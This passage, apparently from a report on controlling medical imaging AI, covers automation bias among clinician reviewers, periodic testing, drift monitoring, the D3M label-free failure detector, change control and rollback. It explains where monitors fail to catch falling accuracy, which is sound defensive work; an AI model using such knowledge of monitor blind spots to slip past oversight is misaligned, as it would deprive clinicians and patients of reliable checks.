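Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the model's. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians did this for 1,300 readings of ear images. After seeing the model's answer, they corrected 384 errors and lost 46 correct diagnoses. But when a correct first diagnosis conflicted with the model's, they gave it up 13 times and kept it at most 33 times. Recording a first answer didn't stop clinicians from abandoning correct ones, but the hospital can use the record to find the cases where they changed their minds and ask another reader about them.

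Rosbach and colleagues measured how far advice moves an estimate. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do so again with AI advice at least two weeks later. One common measure of influence is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI suggests 60% and the final estimate is 45%, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. In a related statistical model, the advice influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct assessment. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Reviewers who must approve an output every few seconds may therefore make larger errors, even if they follow wrong advice no more often.

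In some tasks, experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by software errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans on which the software had marked harmless features as aneurysms. With the false marks, the share of ratings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. In the mammogram study, however, very experienced readers were also misled, so a manufacturer shouldn't assume that senior staff will catch the errors.

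Hospitals can also choose which outputs reviewers see. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 US clinicians made treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions made their decisions less accurate, and withholding those predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But when the system withheld a prediction, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. This effect appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before, who may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

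A system can show a warning beside an output instead of withholding it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested this with 72 physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not. The traffic light may work less well in practice, because errors that researchers insert are probably easier for other models to recognise than errors that all the models tend to make.

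In most of these experiments, between 30% and 50% of the advice was wrong. In practice, reviewers may see an error in only 1% of outputs or less, which gives them little reason to stay alert and little practice at recognising errors. A hospital can measure its reviewers' detection probability by mixing archived scans on which the model is known to fail into ordinary reading sessions. Only a measured figure like this should count under the rule for crediting controls.

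### Periodic local testing

Radiotherapy clinics regularly measure the dose their machines deliver. Mercolli and colleagues recommend that clinics test models in a similar way, independently of the manufacturer. They propose a test set that covers the software's intended use and includes corrupted, random and deliberately disruptive inputs to test whether checks elsewhere in the workflow respond.

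A simple periodic test runs the model on the same set of stored scans every month. If the model's parameters have not changed, it should normally give the same output for each scan. If it does not, something in the software has changed, and staff can detect this without any labels.

Stored scans are especially useful before an update. Suppose a clinic runs the old and new versions on the same 2,000 labelled scans, and they disagree on 12. The new version is right on one of these and wrong on 11, so the number of failures rises from 20 to 30. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would do this badly on the 12 scans only about 0.3% of the time. If the clinic had instead tested the versions on separate sets of 2,000 scans and found 20 and 30 failures, it could easily have attributed the difference to chance.

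Testing the model on stored scans can't reveal a change in the scanner, because those scans were made before the change. To detect it, staff need new images, for example of a test object that they scan every month. They can then compare the images and the model's outputs with earlier ones.

A fixed test set is also a poor check on rare cases. If a certain kind of tumour appears in one scan in 1,000, a random set of 200 scans has an 82% chance of containing none. Staff can add known rare cases by hand, but not kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The set also stays the same when the hospital's patients change, so staff have to renew part of it from time to time.

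### Monitoring inputs, outputs and outcomes

Monitoring in use means tracking the model on the cases it handles in practice instead of on a test set. The inputs, such as patients' ages, scanner types and image brightness, are the easiest to track. Staff can notice a new scanner on its first day, but many changes in the inputs do not affect the model's accuracy.

A hospital can also monitor the model's outputs, such as the share of scans it marks. This catches drastic changes but can miss smaller ones that are still dangerous. Suppose a model normally marks 100 of 2,000 scans a month, and 12 of the marked scans contain tumours. If it begins to miss half of these tumours, it will mark about 94 scans. The monthly number normally varies by about 10 in either direction, so nobody would notice the drop.

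Outcomes show most directly whether the model was right, but they arrive late; interval cancers may take up to two years to appear. Hospitals should count outcomes systematically rather than rely on physicians' impressions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly classified some fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as not. The physicians treated the patients and saw results showing that both groups responded equally, yet they struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

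### How many labelled cases reveal a doubled error rate

A hospital can ask experts to label a random sample of recent scans rather than wait for patient outcomes. Suppose the model's error rate was 1% and may have risen to 2%. The hospital sets an alarm to go off if the sample contains more errors than chance would usually produce at a 1% error rate.

| Labelled scans | Errors expected at 1% | Errors expected at 2% | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the doubling |
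|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 5 errors | 5% | 37% |
| 500 | 5 | 10 | 10 errors | 3% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 errors | 5% | 85% |

With 200 labelled scans, the hospital would probably miss the change. It would need about 1,000 for a good chance of noticing it, which would take almost a year if experts labelled 20 scans a week. Checking the running total every week would also cause more false alarms unless the hospital raised the threshold.

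The table applies only if the hospital knows the old error rate exactly. If it estimated the 1% from a sample, it needs roughly 1,800 labelled scans from before the change and 1,800 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. A change that affects only some scans is even harder to detect from the overall rate. If the error rate rises from 1% to 10% on a scanner that produces 5% of the images, the overall rate rises only to 1.45%. The hospital should therefore sample scans from new equipment separately.

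### D3M

Because labels are scarce, researchers have looked for signs of falling accuracy that do not require them. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M. It rests on the idea that many slightly different models can fit the training data equally well. If these models start to disagree about new cases, the training data probably did not settle the right answers there. D3M has three steps:

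1. **Train.** Developers build the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The average over this range determines the model's usual answer.
2. **Calibrate.** They take a batch of familiar cases that they kept out of training. For each case, a program draws many alternative answers from the range of scores, which gives many alternative sets of answers for the batch. It calculates how often each set disagrees with the usual answers and records the highest rate. Repeating this with many batches shows which rates are normal.
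3. **Deploy.** The program calculates the highest disagreement rate for a batch of new, unlabelled cases. It raises an alarm if the rate is among the top 10%, for example, of those recorded during calibration.

The researchers tested D3M on three collections in which a model's accuracy was known to fall. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm, averaged over ten runs.

| New data | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
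|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A new collection of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Lymph node images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% |

D3M worked well on the lymph node images and poorly on the heart records, where results also varied greatly from run to run. An older method, Detectron, detected 82% of the batches of 50 heart records. But it needs the original training data and further training during use, which a hospital may be unable to provide for privacy reasons.

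Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 was about as accurate on data from later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more patients of other ages, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change.

The permitted rate of false alarms affects staff workload. A hospital that checks 20,000 scans a year in batches of 50 would check 400 batches. If 10% of unchanged batches trigger an alarm, staff would have to investigate 40 false alarms a year. The three collections involved changes known to reduce accuracy, so the results do not show that D3M would detect a rise in errors from 1% to 2%.

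The mathematical guarantees hold only if the definition of a correct answer stays the same. If a hospital changes its definition of pneumonia, a model can become less accurate without any new disagreement. The proofs also cover only tasks with two classes and an idealised version of D3M that searches all models that fit the training data, whereas the practical version samples some of them. Even the idealised version can miss a fall in accuracy if disagreement does not rise with it, as may happen when every alternative model misses the same tumours in dense tissue with high confidence.

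### Change control

An alarm is useful only if somebody has decided how to respond to it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a hospital committee could review D3M's alarms, and they mention retraining, a closer audit and shadow deployment as possible responses. In a shadow deployment, a new version processes real cases alongside the old one, but clinicians do not see the new version's output.

Change control is the set of rules for making such changes safely, and it starts with records. For every output, the system should store the versions of the model and of the software that prepares the images, the alarm thresholds in force, and the scanner used. Without these records, a hospital that discovers a missed tumour two years later can't tell which version missed it or which other patients to recall.

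The manufacturer should also decide in advance what triggers retraining, such as 16 errors in 1,000 labelled scans, so that it is not tempted to explain away each bad result. Retraining is not always the right response. For example, if a wrong scanner setting causes the errors, it is better to correct the setting.

An update can invalidate both the estimated failure rate and the detection probability measured on the old version's failures, because the new version may fail on different scans. Reviewers may have learned to look carefully at images on which the old version was weak, and they have no such experience with the new one. Developers also have to repeat D3M's calibration, because the normal rate of disagreement may have changed. For a small update, comparing the two versions on stored scans may show that nearly all outputs are the same, and the manufacturer can then concentrate on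 those that differ.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. It is quick if the hospital has kept that version ready to run, and it restores the old estimates as long as the conditions of use haven't changed. If the hospital has replaced its scanners in the meantime, the old version may do worse than the new one.

Manufacturers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. In the earlier example, a faulty update harmed 60 more patients in a month across 200 hospitals. If only ten hospitals had received it at first, it would have harmed three more in that time. The smaller number also makes the problem harder to notice from injuries alone, so those ten hospitals need closer monitoring than usual.

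### Present and later patients

Most of these controls cannot help the patient whose scan the model has just misread.

| Control | Can it protect the present patient? | Whom else can it protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each output | Yes, if the reviewer notices the error in time | Later patients, if the reviewer reports it |
| Test of an update before release | Not applicable | Everyone whom the faulty update would have affected |
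| Monthly test on fixed cases | No | Patients after the test |
| Monitoring of inputs and outputs, including D3M | Usually not, because it judges groups of cases | Patients after the alarm |
| Labelled samples | Only if an expert labels the scan before treatment | Patients after the alarm |
| Outcome records | No | Patients after the hospital recognises the pattern |
| Rollback | No | Patients after the change |

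In the formula for expected harm, review belongs in the detection probability. Monitoring instead limits how long a raised failure rate lasts:

additional harms = additional harms per year × years until correction

In the example of 20,000 scans a year, a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% causes 200 additional failures a year. If the detection and injury rates stay the same, this means two additional harms a year. A hospital that corrects the problem after three months instead of a year reduces the expected number of additional harms from 2 to 0.5.
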